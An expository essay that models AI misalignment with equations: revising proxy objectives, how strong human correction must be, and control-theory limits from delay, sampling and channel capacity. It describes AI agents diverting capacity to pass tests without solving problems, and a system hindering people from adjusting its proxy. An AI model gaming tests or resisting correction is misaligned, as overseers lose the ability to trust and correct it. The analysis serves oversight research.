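which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute i. In the recommender it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start this is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so a unit of resources is worth seven times as much in the proxy as outside it. Theorem 3 states the general rule. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, and scores them by the true utility function with everything else frozen at its current value, then every efficient move that raises the proxy also makes the world better than it was, as long as the state stays within some neighbourhood of where it began. The restriction to a neighbourhood is necessary because sensitivities change as resources move. After day 40 in the table,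 diversity and well-being are the more sensitive attributes and the old proxy directs resources the wrong way.

Proposition 4 uses the neighbourhood to limit the time between revisions. If the state never moves faster than ε, it can travel at most εδ in the time δ between revisions. Revisions are frequent enough if the ball of radius εδ around the current state lies entirely inside the neighbourhood where proxy gains are real gains. Because the condition depends only on the product εδ, a system that works ten times as fast needs revising ten times as often. In Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that proxies revised "fast enough" need not define what people want in the long run and can instead give "local directions of improvement". A referee in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper, compared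 the result to gradient descent, in which small enough steps always improve a function as long as its slope is not zero.

For the recommender, the radius is √72, or about 8.5. This is the distance from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (7, 1, 1, 7), the nearest point the system can reach by an efficient move that leaves utility no higher than 16. At that point, the system has raised ad revenue by reducing only diversity. On the symmetric path in the table, the state moves at 10v/q a day when diversity and well-being are both q, which is 1.4v at first and 2v at the peak. The top speed multiplied by the interval must stay below 8.5, so the interval can be at most about 4.1/v days. The gain on this path actually lasts 6/v days, so the condition is stricter than this path requires. It has to be strict because the designers don't know which efficient path the system will take.

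### Why a fixed interval becomes too long

The safe neighbourhood shrinks as the state improves. On the symmetric path, a proxy that starts with its own attributes at p and the others at q has used up its gain after (q − p)/v days. This time falls from 6/v days at the start to 1.8/v days once the state reaches (4, 4, 5.8, 5.8).

Suppose v is 0.1 and the designers can revise the proxy every 25 days. On day 25 utility is 19.3, and ad revenue and engagement quality are still the most sensitive attributes, so the designers keep the proxy. By day 50 utility is 19.5, and diversity and well-being have become the most sensitive. If the designers switched to a proxy of those two and both grew by 0.1 a day for 25 days, the state would overshoot in the other direction and utility would drop to 19.1. They do better to stop at 19.5, which achieves 87% of the possible gain. If they could revise the proxy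 every 15 days, they would stop at 19.9.

A shorter interval between revisions lets the system get closer to the best state, but with quickly diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that improvement can continue until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, provided that the interval δ is small enough. For any fixed interval, improvement is guaranteed only until slightly before that point.

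The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, says that how often the proxy is revised matters even though changes in the model are reversible. In the recommender, a late revision can restore all the lost diversity, so the only loss is the time spent in worse states. In real communities, however, members who leave may not come back. If they don't, the loss of well-being is permanent, and the proxy must be revised more often than the model implies.

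### Combining revision with limited side effects

Repeated revision can stall well below the best state. For example, when the recommender is at (3, 3, 3, 8.5), the squares again add up to 100 and utility is 17.5. Ad revenue, engagement quality and diversity are equally sensitive, so no two attributes stand out as the right proxy. If the designers choose ad revenue and engagement quality, they hope the system will draw on well-being, which is plentiful, but an efficient system may draw on diversity instead. If it raises ad revenue from 3 to 4 this way, diversity drops to 1.4 and utility falls by 0.6.

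The remedy is to forbid changes to any attribute the proxy omits. If the omitted attributes stay constant, and the proxy is the true utility function with those attributes fixed at their current values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility (Proposition 2). On its own, this restriction limits how much the system can achieve, because it can change only the attributes in the proxy. If the proxy is also revised, the system can reach the best state, provided each new proxy consists of the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one (Proposition 5).

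From (3, 3, 3, 8.5), the first such proxy could be ad revenue and well-being. The system moves resources from well-being to ad revenue until both are at 6.4, and utility reaches 18.8. The next could be engagement quality and ad revenue, which settle at 5 each and bring utility to 19.4. The last is diversity and well-being, which also settle at 5 each, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. No proxy can overshoot while the other attributes stay fixed, so a long interval between revisions only delays progress, and the rate condition no longer applies.

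This approach requires the system to leave unchanged a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it, which may be harder than revising the proxy frequently. Another NeurIPS referee pointed out that keeping attributes constant can also be the wrong goal in a world that changes by itself. If the environment contains a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy, the system has to keep cutting the tree back. The referee concluded that the approach suits only environments where the system is the sole source of change.

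### What the designers have to know

Both methods of revision require the designers to see the whole state and know the sensitivities. This is awkward for the recommender's designers, who left well-being out of the proxy because they could hardly measure it, but need to know how much of it remains to decide when to put it back. Neth argues that if people could measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, they would have little reason to use a proxy. The referee who brought up the growing tree made the same objection and added that the designers would also have to know the constraint function, which describes how all the attributes trade off against each other.

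A partial answer to Neth's objection is that a revision requires only one assessment every few weeks, whereas training a recommender requires a score for every item it might show, within a fraction of a second. A user survey is useless for scoring items but may be good enough to show that well-being has become scarce. To choose the attributes, the designers also need to know only which sensitivities rank highest, not their exact values. At the start of the example the ratio is seven to one, so even quite poor estimates would pick out the right pair. At (4, 4, 5.8, 5.8) the ratio is about 1.5 to one and mistakes are more likely, but by then only 0.3 of the possible gain of 4 is left. Neth's objection therefore weakens the claim that revision reaches the best state much more than the claim that it can secure most of the benefit. The objection still applies fully where nobody can assess a missing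 attribute even occasionally.

Neth also objects that the result relies on compactness and so excludes utility functions with a lowest value. This matters less than it may seem, because the proof of Theorem 3 compares only nearby states and never uses compactness, even though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume it throughout their treatment of revision.

A proxy can also fail by including every attribute that matters but weighting them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the model to such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They show that, when the set of possible states is bounded, some proxy that rises with every attribute can drive utility to a level η or below exactly when some efficient state has a utility of at most η. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. In the recommender, the worst efficient state has one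 attribute at 10 and the rest at 0. A proxy that includes all four attributes but weights ad revenue a thousand times as heavily as the others ends almost exactly at that state, with a utility of 10, compared with 14.1 for the original proxy, which ignored two attributes. Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist and make no claim about how often training would produce one, but revisions evidently have to correct weights as well as omissions.

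Writing down a complete objective at the start, instead of revising a proxy, can require millions of bits of information from the designers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate that, under their assumptions, a highly capable system whose objective scores only outcomes needs at least D/p bits. The term p is the highest average chance that the system could bring about any particular outcome if it tried, and D measures how far the required performance exceeds what the system would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the required performance is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the designers must supply at least 2.3 million bits, whereas a single choice between two answers supplies at most one.

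The number is so large because a fixed objective has to cover every situation the system might encounter. Marklund and colleagues assume that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others (or, in a second version, of others outside its own group), which is surely too pessimistic. Their point about repairs depends less on this assumption. Designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Revising the proxy removes the need for such a list, because each version has to be right only about the states the system can reach before the next revision. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, even without revisions, a proxy carrying very little information can do better than no optimisation if the optimisation is weak enough.

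### Whether the steps add up

Proposition 4 chains together many small improvements, which works because each one raises true utility. If the designers check each step only against another proxy, the steps together may not improve true utility. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a program that repeatedly replaces itself with a version that solves more test problems within a time limit. Suppose the program initially solves 100 problems correctly but too slowly to count. Each accepted version solves one more problem in time and loses two that the old version solved slowly. The measured score rises from 0 to 50 while the number of problems the program can solve at any speed falls from 100 to 50. Checking more often in the same way would not help, because the score rises at every step. The proposed remedy is to keep the short time limit for routine checks and occasionally re-evaluate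 with a longer one.

In practice, too, a repaired proxy may work for only a limited time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this by training new systems on proxies already corrected with feedback. The corrected proxies for traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic all still produced near-optimal behaviour. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the repair had covered. This fits the idea that a proxy is valid only close to what its repair covered, though it is one environment out of three.

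Neth suggests a more modest procedure, "chill optimization", for designers who cannot estimate sensitivities. They build the best proxy they can, run it until they notice things getting worse, then stop and try to build a better one. They need to know only whether utility is rising or falling, but they lose the guarantee of improvement, since a bad proxy may do harm from the start.

Even this knowledge can come late. If the recommender's designers can detect a fall in utility only once it exceeds 0.5, then with v = 0.1 utility peaks on day 40 and they notice the fall on day 50, halfway to the point where the entire gain is gone. Neth adds that the effects of optimisation may be delayed, and that utility may fall for unrelated reasons, in which case the designers would abandon a proxy that was doing good. The model includes neither complication. It assumes that each new proxy takes effect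 at once and redirects the system completely, whereas many real corrections take time and remove only part of the gap.

The model also assumes that the system will accept a revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that preserving interactivity is key to their solution, and give the example of a system that hinders people from adjusting its proxy. A short interval between revisions doesn't protect against such a system, because the next revision may never happen.

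## How strong the correction must be

When moderators remove some of the harmful posts a recommender has promoted, the recommender keeps promoting others. With partial correction like this, the size of the gap between the system's behaviour and its intended objective depends on how fast the system widens it and how fast people close it.

### A balance of rates

In the simplest model, three things change the gap x. A constant push adds v per unit of time, the gap adds a fraction a of its own size, and correction removes a fraction k:

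dx/dt = v + ax − kx.

This equation is an illustration, not an established law of AI systems. For a recommender, x might be the points lost on a user survey, with time measured in months. If changing tastes increase the loss by 2 points a month, v = 2. If the recommender also learns from clicks on its own bad recommendations, and this adds 10% of the existing loss each month, a = 0.1.

The gap stops changing when v = (k − a)x. If k exceeds a, it therefore settles at

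x* = v/(k − a),

and any departure from x* shrinks in proportion to e^(−(k − a)t). If k is less than a, the exponent is positive and the gap grows without limit, ever faster. At exactly k = a, correction only cancels the self-reinforcement, and the gap grows by v every month.

| Correction strength k | Steady gap with a = 0.1 | Steady gap with a = 0 | Months for a disturbance to shrink by 63%, with a = 0.1 |
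|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | none | 20 | never |
| 0.05 | none | 40 | never |

Without self-reinforcement, halving the correction effort doubles the gap, whatever the starting level. Any effort above zero keeps the gap bounded, but no finite effort removes it. With self-reinforcement of a = 0.1, the correction threshold is k = 0.1, and the gap is very sensitive to k just above it. Lowering k from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the gap from 20 to 40, and lowering it further to 0.1 leaves no steady state.

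A constant push sets no threshold for correction only if correction grows with the gap. If a team can repair at most c points a month, the gap instead follows dx/dt = v + ax − c. Even with a = 0, it then grows whenever c is less than v. With v = 2, a = 0.1 and c = 4, the team can close any gap below 20, but a gap above 20 keeps growing, so one bad month can make the gap too large for the team to close. The balance equation also leaves out delay, which can make a strong correction overshoot. An audit that misses most failures adds little to k.

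### When a constant push leaves a residue

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment as something people have to keep maintaining. Their measure of alignment, written y here, runs from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

dy/dt = T(1 − y) − ηΔm·y.

T is the share of human time spent on steering and verifying AI agents. The measurability gap, Δm, is the share of tasks that agents can do for less than a human wage, minus the share whose results people can afford to check. The equation counts Δm only when it is positive. The parameter η is how readily agents drift from human intent for a given Δm. Alignment settles at

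y* = T/(T + ηΔm).

The gap x = 1 − y changes at the rate ηΔm − (T + ηΔm)x. In the terms of the balance equation, the push v is ηΔm, the correction strength k is T, and a is −ηΔm. Here a is negative because a system that has already drifted has less alignment left to lose. Any positive T preserves some alignment, so there is no threshold.

The correction may still preserve too little alignment. With η = 1 and Δm = 0.4, alignment settles at 0.2 for T = 0.1 and at 0.56 for T = 0.5. Keeping it at 0.9 requires T = 9ηΔm. Since T is a share of human time and cannot exceed 1, this is impossible when η = 1 and Δm is above 0.11.

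Catalini and colleagues expect Δm to widen because more computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, while the cost of checking a task depends on human experience. In their model, experience settles at the sum of routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If automation halves routine work and nobody adds simulated practice, experience eventually halves and every task costs twice as much to check. The push v therefore rises as automation spreads, and a level of verification that was adequate becomes inadequate even if nobody reduces it.

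Firms could respond by using AI to verify AI. This lowers the measured Δm, but a checker built like the system it checks is likely to miss the same errors, so Catalini and colleagues multiply η by a penalty κ that they take to be much larger than 1. They conclude that alignment falls, but their equation gives this result only if κ is larger than the factor by which Δm falls. For example, if automated checking cuts Δm from 0.4 to 0.1, then with T = 0.5 and η = 1 alignment falls from 0.56 to 0.33 for κ = 10, but rises to 0.71 for κ = 2. κ has to be measured, and it probably differs between a checker that runs code and one that reads an argument.

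Elsewhere, the paper uses an equation in which safety work and the values inherited from human data raise alignment at a rate that does not depend on the current gap, much like the team with a fixed capacity c. If the combined rate exceeds ηΔm, alignment keeps rising to its maximum, and if it falls short, alignment keeps falling. The paper therefore implies a threshold in this equation but not in the other, where people correct more when the gap is larger.

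In Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the push comes from a changing world. The authors, at Google DeepMind, model a user with values U, a personal assistant with a model M of those values, and an environment E, which stands for the values that would serve the user best in present conditions. When E moves at a constant speed v, the other two follow it:

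dU/dt = α(M − U) + w(E − U),

dM/dt = λ(U − M).

The user learns from the environment at rate w, and the assistant learns from the user at rate λ. The parameter α, which Tomašev and colleagues call alignment strength, is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record of the user's values. In the long run all three move at speed v, which requires the assistant to trail the user by v/λ. This is the balance equation with a = 0 and k = λ, and α has no effect on the result. The user trails the environment by

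v(1 + α/λ)/w.

Here w is the correction strength, and a larger α increases the assistant's influence on the user. With the default settings (v = 0.002 per step, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user trails the environment by 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's influence. Raising α to 0.5 increases the user's lag to 0.24. The assistant trails the user by 0.02 in both cases.

"Alignment strength" α is not the same as correction strength. Whether a higher α does harm depends on the intended objective. If the assistant should serve the values its user holds now, only the drift speed and the learning rate λ matter. If it should help the user adapt, a higher α makes things worse, assuming E is the right target. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to older values can protect people when norms move in a harmful direction, such as towards weaker human rights.

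They also simulated a sudden, extreme shift in norms. The population with α = 0.5 still had badly outdated values when the run ended after 150 steps, and they describe it as trapped. But their equations for a single user and assistant have no threshold, and the user always catches up after one shock. With the default settings, the slowest-shrinking part of the gap takes about 20 steps to shrink by 63% when α = 0, 46 steps when α = 0.1 and 128 steps when α = 0.5. Recovery at α = 0.5 may therefore be too slow to help in practice.

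The proposed remedy is to weaken α while the user is far from E and raise λ at the same time, so that the assistant's record doesn't pull the user back later. This requires measuring the distance from E. Tomašev and colleagues say that in practice designers would have to approximate that distance with proxy signals, which brings back the original problem.

### When the gap feeds itself

Selection among many agents can produce a threshold. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, considers a population of AI agents with somewhat different goals. Agents whose goals happen to pay gain resources and so count for more in the population's average goal. That average drifts towards whatever pays, while a controller pulls it back towards a target. If goals differ along a single dimension, the distance x between the average and the target changes at the rate

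dx/dt = σ²g − kx,

where σ² is the variance of goals across the population and g is how much faster an agent's resources grow for each unit its goal moves away from the target. Selection needs both a reward for deviating and some variety to act on, so the drift is zero if either σ² or g is zero. With σ² = 4, g = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the drift is 2 and the average settles 4 units from the target.

If the drift strengthens as the population moves away, the increase per unit of distance is the self-reinforcing growth rate a, and control must exceed it. With several dimensions, k must exceed the fastest rate at which the drift amplifies a small deviation in any pattern of goals. (Formally, this rate is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the drift's derivative.)

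Qian gives the remaining distance as the drift divided by k. This is correct if the drift is measured where the population settles. With v = 2, a = 0.1 and k = 0.2, the drift at the target is 2, which would give a distance of 10, but the population settles at 20, where the drift is 4. Someone who used the drift measured in a well-aligned population would therefore underestimate how far the population will eventually move.

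Qian argues that changing incentives is better than strengthening control, because setting g to zero removes the drift, while control only counteracts it. For partial changes, the two are equally effective in the formula, since halving g or doubling k halves the distance. The choice then depends on how difficult each change would be, which the formula leaves out. A better argument for incentives is that they can also change a. If resources grow fastest when an agent's goal is exactly on target, selection itself returns the population to the target, and a is negative.

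A pre-registered experiment with populations of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, could not test the formula for the remaining distance. In all 72 runs, the variety of goals collapsed below the preset minimum, and the populations jumped between a few settled states instead of shifting gradually as incentives and control varied. Qian now presents the formula as a mathematical result without a known application to populations of language models. In an unplanned observation near the boundary between two states, lowering g brought every run into alignment, while raising k had no effect. This favours changing incentives over strengthening control, but it is one exploratory result from a system that did not behave as the equation assumes.

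*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes how misalignment reinforces itself through agents' expectations. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the problem. It values both the profit its firm expects to keep and a score from the unauthorised task. As agents divert more capacity in total, a common loss that destroys part of every firm's income becomes more likely. The loss does not affect the score, so when agents expect a higher risk of it, useful work becomes less attractive by comparison and they divert more.

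The feedback gain, Γ, is how much further diversion one extra unit of diversion causes. It equals e × K, where e is the proportional fall in the share of profits firms expect to keep for each extra unit diverted, and K is the extra diversion that each unit of that fall causes once wages have adjusted. If e = 5 and K = 0.1, then Γ = 0.5. An initial increase of 0.1 then leads to a further 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, for a total of 0.2. The total is finite only if Γ is below 1, in which case it equals the initial increase multiplied by 1/(1 − Γ).

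The corresponding quantity in the balance equation is a/k, because

v/(k − a) = (v/k) × 1/(1 − a/k).

With a = 0.1 and k = 0.2, the ratio is 0.5, and self-reinforcement doubles the gap from 10 to 20.

Unlike a/k with fixed rates, Γ changes with the amount of diversion. Pinter derives

Γ = e / ((1 − γ)/c + 1/(b₀ + b)),

where c is useful capacity, b is diverted capacity, γ is the percentage rise in output from 1% more useful capacity, and b₀ sets how soon the score's returns diminish. The two terms in the denominator restrain diversion. Useful capacity becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, partly because firms with less of it hire fewer people and wages fall. The score also rewards each further unit of diversion less than the one before.

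In Pinter's main example, where total capacity is 1, these forces balance at diversion levels of about 0.03, 0.35 and 0.87, where the formula gives gains of roughly 0.6, 1.4 and 0.4 respectively. If agents expect the amount of diversion they last saw, small departures from 0.03 or 0.87 die out, while a departure from 0.35 grows until the economy reaches one of the other two levels. Diversion never grows without limit, because capacity is finite and the last useful units are very valuable. Pinter does not model how a real economy would move between these states.

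The correction an economy needs depends on whether it is in the good or the bad state. In Pinter's model, firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers the weight ψ that an agent places on its score. In the example ψ is 0.023. When the model is solved again with ψ 10% lower, diversion drops from 0.03 to about 0.006 in the good state, but only from 0.87 to about 0.85 in the bad one. If ψ instead rises above 0.0272, the good state disappears, and diversion jumps from about 0.15 to about 0.90. If the economy then stays in the bad state for as long as that state exists, ψ must fall below 0.0167 to undo the jump, nearly 40% below the level that triggered it.

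When all firms verify more, useful production rises, which raises wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable and so offset part of the reduction in diversion. Pinter finds that extra verification can therefore fail to improve human welfare, but that moving a little spending from new AI capacity to verification does improve it if firms had chosen both amounts for their own profit.

### Where the models agree and clash

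The table puts each model into the terms of the balance equation.

| Model | Gap | Push | Self-reinforcement | Correction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues, main equation | 1 − alignment | ηΔm | −ηΔm | verification time T | none |
| Tomašev and colleagues, assistant behind user | v/λ when settled | drift speed v | 0 | assistant's learning rate λ | none |
| Tomašev and colleagues, user behind environment | v(1 + α/λ)/w when settled | v(1 + α/λ) | 0 | user's learning rate w | none |
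| Qian | distance of average goal from target | drift at the target | growth of drift with distance | control strength k | k = a |
| Pinter | diverted capacity | reward from the score | increases with common risk | scarcity of useful work, diminishing score | Γ = 1 |

In the models of Catalini, Tomašev and Qian, a steady push leaves a gap that finite correction cannot remove. Pinter's model allows an exception. In the example, if ψ is at or below 0.020, zero diversion is a possible outcome, because an agent would lose more than it gained by diverting the first unit. An agent can then have the wrong objective without acting on it. Whether a small push always leaves a gap thus depends on whether misbehaviour brings the agent some loss from the first unit.

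The models also differ over what happens when correction is too weak. In Catalini's main equation and in Tomašev's, performance declines gradually and extra effort restores it gradually. In Qian's equation, the gap can keep growing. In Pinter's example, the system jumps to a bad but stable state, and reversing the jump takes a much stronger correction than preventing it. Qian's experiment looked more like Pinter's example than like Qian's own equation, since the populations also changed in jumps. Designers can safely find the right level of effort by trial and error if decline is gradual, but not if a small reduction might cause a jump.

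### What would have to be measured

Evidence for these models is thin. Tomašev and colleagues tested theirs only in simulation, and Catalini and colleagues draw illustrative curves for their alignment equation. Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameters, which gives opinions rather than measurements of how AI agents behave. The language models' central answers produced a single outcome, with fairly little diversion and little amplification through common risk.

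Observing a steady gap is not enough to tell whether a threshold is near. If k = 0.5, a gap of 5 fits both v = 2 with a = 0.1 and v = 2.5 with a = 0. The system with a = 0.1 runs away if k drops to 0.1, while the other settles at 25. To distinguish them, designers can measure the steady gap at two strengths of correction. The balance equation implies

1/x* = (k − a)/v,

so a graph of 1/x* against k is a straight line that reaches zero at the threshold. Gaps of 5 at k = 0.5 and 20 at k = 0.2 give values of 0.2 and 0.05, and the line through them reaches zero at k = 0.1. The designers have then located the threshold without crossing it. They can also disturb the system slightly and time its recovery, which happens at the rate k − a whatever the value of v. If recovery becomes slower while the correction effort stays the same, the system has moved closer to the threshold.

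Both methods need repeated measurements of the intended objective, at least on a sample that the system cannot influence. They also assume that a and k stay constant as the gap changes. In Pinter's example, they would falsely reassure designers who measured only at low levels of diversion, where Γ is well below 1.

Some tests would apply to only one model. In Catalini and colleagues' main equation, the ratio of alignment to misalignment, y/(1 − y), settles at T/(ηΔm), so doubling the time spent verifying the same kind of work should double the ratio. A company could check this by randomly assigning extra reviewing hours to some teams. For the assistant model, researchers would vary the learning rate and the assistant's influence on its user separately, and see whether only the learning rate changes how far the assistant lags behind. To test Pinter's mechanism, they would have to measure whether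 agents divert more when they expect a common loss, and by how much. Testing Qian's equation would first require a population of capable agents that keep different goals long enough for selection to act on them.

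## Limits set by delay, sampling and channel capacity

The balance equation, dx/dt = v + ax − kx, assumes that people see the gap x exactly and correct it at once, so a stronger correction always helps. Real moderators work from last week's reports, check occasionally, and may learn little more than that something is wrong. Control theory, the study of how to steer systems by feedback, describes limits on how late, infrequent and uninformative feedback can be before it fails. These limits matter most for unstable processes, in which a deviation grows by itself.

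A recommender that shows too many sensational posts and learns from the clicks they attract might see that excess double every 7 days. Its self-reinforcing growth rate is then a = (ln 2)/7, or about 0.099 a day. Because a late correction can overshoot, x is now positive when the recommender shows too many such posts and negative when it shows too few. The model assumes that both errors reinforce themselves.

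### How late a correction can come

Leave out the constant push v, and let the correction respond to the gap as it was τ days ago:

x′(t) = ax(t) − kx(t − τ).

If the gap changes slowly, the old reading x(t − τ) is roughly x − τx′. Substituting this gives

(1 − kτ)x′ = (a − k)x.

The gap then shrinks if k is above a and kτ is below 1, which is possible only if aτ is below 1. The exact analysis gives the same limit on the delay. For the recommender, 1/a is about 10 days, so no value of k shrinks the gap unless τ is shorter than that.

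The approximation holds only for k close to a, so it does not give the correct upper limit on k. At that limit the gap neither grows nor shrinks but swings steadily, like cos ωt. Putting this into the original equation and matching terms gives

k cos ωτ = a and k sin ωτ = ω,

and therefore tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(aτ). As ωτ goes from 0 to π/2, the left side rises from 1 without limit, so a solution exists only if aτ is below 1. The largest permitted k is then √(a² + ω²). Recovery is fastest at k = e^(aτ − 1)/τ, where the gap eventually shrinks at the rate 1/τ − a.

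| Delay (days) | Permitted k (per day) | k with the fastest recovery | Days for each 63% reduction at that k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 to 1.51 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.099 to 0.46 | 0.17 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 0.099 to 0.17 | 0.11 | 23 |
| 9 | 0.099 to 0.12 | 0.10 | 83 |

When a = 0, the upper limit is kτ = π/2, so a delay of 7 days allows k up to about 0.22. A strong, late correction causes swings because the moderators are still responding to the large excess of sensational posts from a week earlier when the excess reaches zero, so they keep cutting. The recommender then shows too few such posts, and another week passes before the moderators respond. At the limit, the gap completes one full swing every 28 days, four times the delay. If the moderators react to the swings by correcting harder, each swing is larger than the last. Below kτ = 1/e, or about 0.37, there are no repeated swings.

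A correction that also responds to how fast the gap was changing can tolerate a longer delay. Adding a term −d·x′(t − τ) changes the condition kτ < 1 to kτ < 1 + d in the slow approximation. Since d must stay below 1, the permitted delay can approach 2/a, which is about 20 days for the recommender. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, cite a proof that no linear controller with fixed settings can do better when the process has a single growing mode. In one of their examples, the correction first pushes the system the wrong way, and the limit falls to 2/a − 2/z, where a smaller z means a longer wrong-way phase.

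These limits apply to a single controller that must work for every delay from zero up to the maximum. If the designers know the delay exactly, they can in principle exceed these limits by predicting today's gap from the old reading and the corrections made since. But the prediction multiplies any error in the old reading by e^(aτ), which would be 16 for the recommender's moderators if their readings were 28 days old.

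### Checks at intervals

Suppose that the moderators correct the recommender every δ days, and that each check removes a fraction c of the gap immediately. Between checks the gap grows by a factor of e^(aδ), so it shrinks in the long run only if

(1 − c)e^(aδ) < 1.

With a = 0.1 a day and c = 0.5, checks must come less than 6.9 days apart. For the recommender the limit is exactly 7 days, because halving the gap once a week only cancels its weekly doubling. Removing 90% of the gap at each check extends the limit to 23 days, and removing 99% to 46. More thorough checks therefore extend the limit only logarithmically, whereas doubling the growth rate always halves it.

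The gap can become very large well before the interval between checks reaches its limit. Suppose changing tastes add 1 point a day to the gap and each check removes 90% of it. With weekly checks, the gap settles into a cycle that peaks at about 13 points. The peak is about 50 points with checks every two weeks and 350 with checks every three weeks, which is still within the limit.

Delay and sampling also compound each other. If moderators act at each check on the reading from the previous one, the gap follows

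xₙ₊₁ = G(xₙ − c·xₙ₋₁),

where G = e^(aδ). It shrinks only if c lies between 1 − 1/G and 1/G. For weekly checks of the recommender, G = 2 and both limits equal 0.5, so no value of c works. With fresh readings, any c between 0.5 and 1.5 would have been enough. If the moderators check every 3.5 days and act on readings 3.5 days old, c can be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71.

### How much information the feedback must carry

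Prompt and frequent feedback still fails if it carries too little information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum. If an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor g at each step, feedback must carry more than log₂ g bits per step to bring it to zero at a steady exponential rate. The recommender's gap doubles every week, so its moderators need more than 1 bit a week, or 1/7 of a bit a day.

Suppose they know only that x lies between −1 and 1. A week later x has doubled, so it could be anywhere between −2 and 2. A one-bit message tells them which half of that range x is in, and subtracting the midpoint of that half brings x back to between −1 and 1. One bit a week therefore stops the uncertainty from growing but does not reduce it. Two bits would identify the right quarter, and the remaining uncertainty would halve every week. A cleverer correction cannot get around this limit, because a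 correction made without information shifts the range of possible gaps but does not narrow it.

In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues extend this argument to several dimensions. The volume of possible states grows by the product of the growth factors above 1, so the bits required for each growing dimension add up. Dimensions that shrink on their own need none. A thousand independent errors that each double weekly require more than 1,000 bits a week. For nonlinear systems, Nair and colleagues prove the same bound with the growth factors measured at the target, if the starting states are bounded and the controller can steer the system to the target. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, and versions for noisy systems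 to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter.

If yes-or-no answers are unreliable, the recommender needs more than one to get a bit of information a week. An answer that is right 90% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, so the recommender would need at least two a week. If the answers are right only 60% of the time, it would need at least 35.

An average rate that would be sufficient with reliable messages may not be enough when messages are unreliable. Suppose that the gap doubles each week if uncorrected and each weekly check removes all of it, but 30% of the checks go missing at random and small new errors arise every week. The average size of the gap stays bounded, because 0.3 × 2 is less than 1, but the average of its square grows without limit, because 0.3 × 4 is more than 1. This happens because rare, long runs of missing checks produce very large gaps. Sahai and Mitter therefore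 use a stricter measure than ordinary channel capacity in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. It requires information about past errors to become reliable quickly enough to stay ahead of their growth.

Feedback must also carry information about what needs correcting. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) shows that measurements must convey information about the unstable part of the state at a minimum rate, however much they convey about everything else. Similarly, a million clicks a day may carry almost no information about whether users are better informed.

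People who receive enough information still need enough ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose the recommender can go wrong in 12 ways and its moderators have three possible responses. If different faults always lead to different outcomes under the same response, at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes will remain, however well the moderators choose. Bringing every fault to the same good outcome would take 12 responses. This limit doesn't apply to an off switch, which leads to the same outcome whatever the fault, so stopping a system takes much less knowledge than repairing it.

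### Safety margins for unstable systems

A system that only just satisfies these conditions is not safe to run. In *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Gunter Stein (1989) complained that his field admired stability theorems but neglected their physical consequences, and he based his argument on a result by Hendrik Bode. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance of frequency ω. For a stable process with a stable controller, the integral of ln S over all frequencies is zero, so feedback that suppresses slow disturbances must amplify faster ones. For an unstable process, the integral is π times the sum of the growth rates, so amplification outweighs suppression.

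Real equipment responds predictably only up to some frequency Ω, so nearly all of this amplification must occur below Ω. If it is spread evenly over those frequencies, the amplification factor is e^(πa/Ω), which is 1.4 for Ω = 10a and 4.8 for Ω = 2a. Stein recommends that Ω be at least ten times the growth rate a. The recommender's correction would then have to respond reliably to changes that complete a cycle in about six days. If a delay of τ limits Ω to roughly 1/τ, this rule gives a delay of about one day, a tenth of the theoretical maximum for proportional correction. At a one-day delay, k can be anywhere within a fifteenfold range, so a poor estimate of a or k does little harm, but at seven days the range is less than twofold.

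The rule includes a safety margin. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had a growth rate of 6 per second and an Ω of about 40, less than seven times the growth rate. According to Stein, several design teams failed to find a controller that met the military's stability standards, and the aircraft flew only under an exemption. It still completed 374 test flights without incident.

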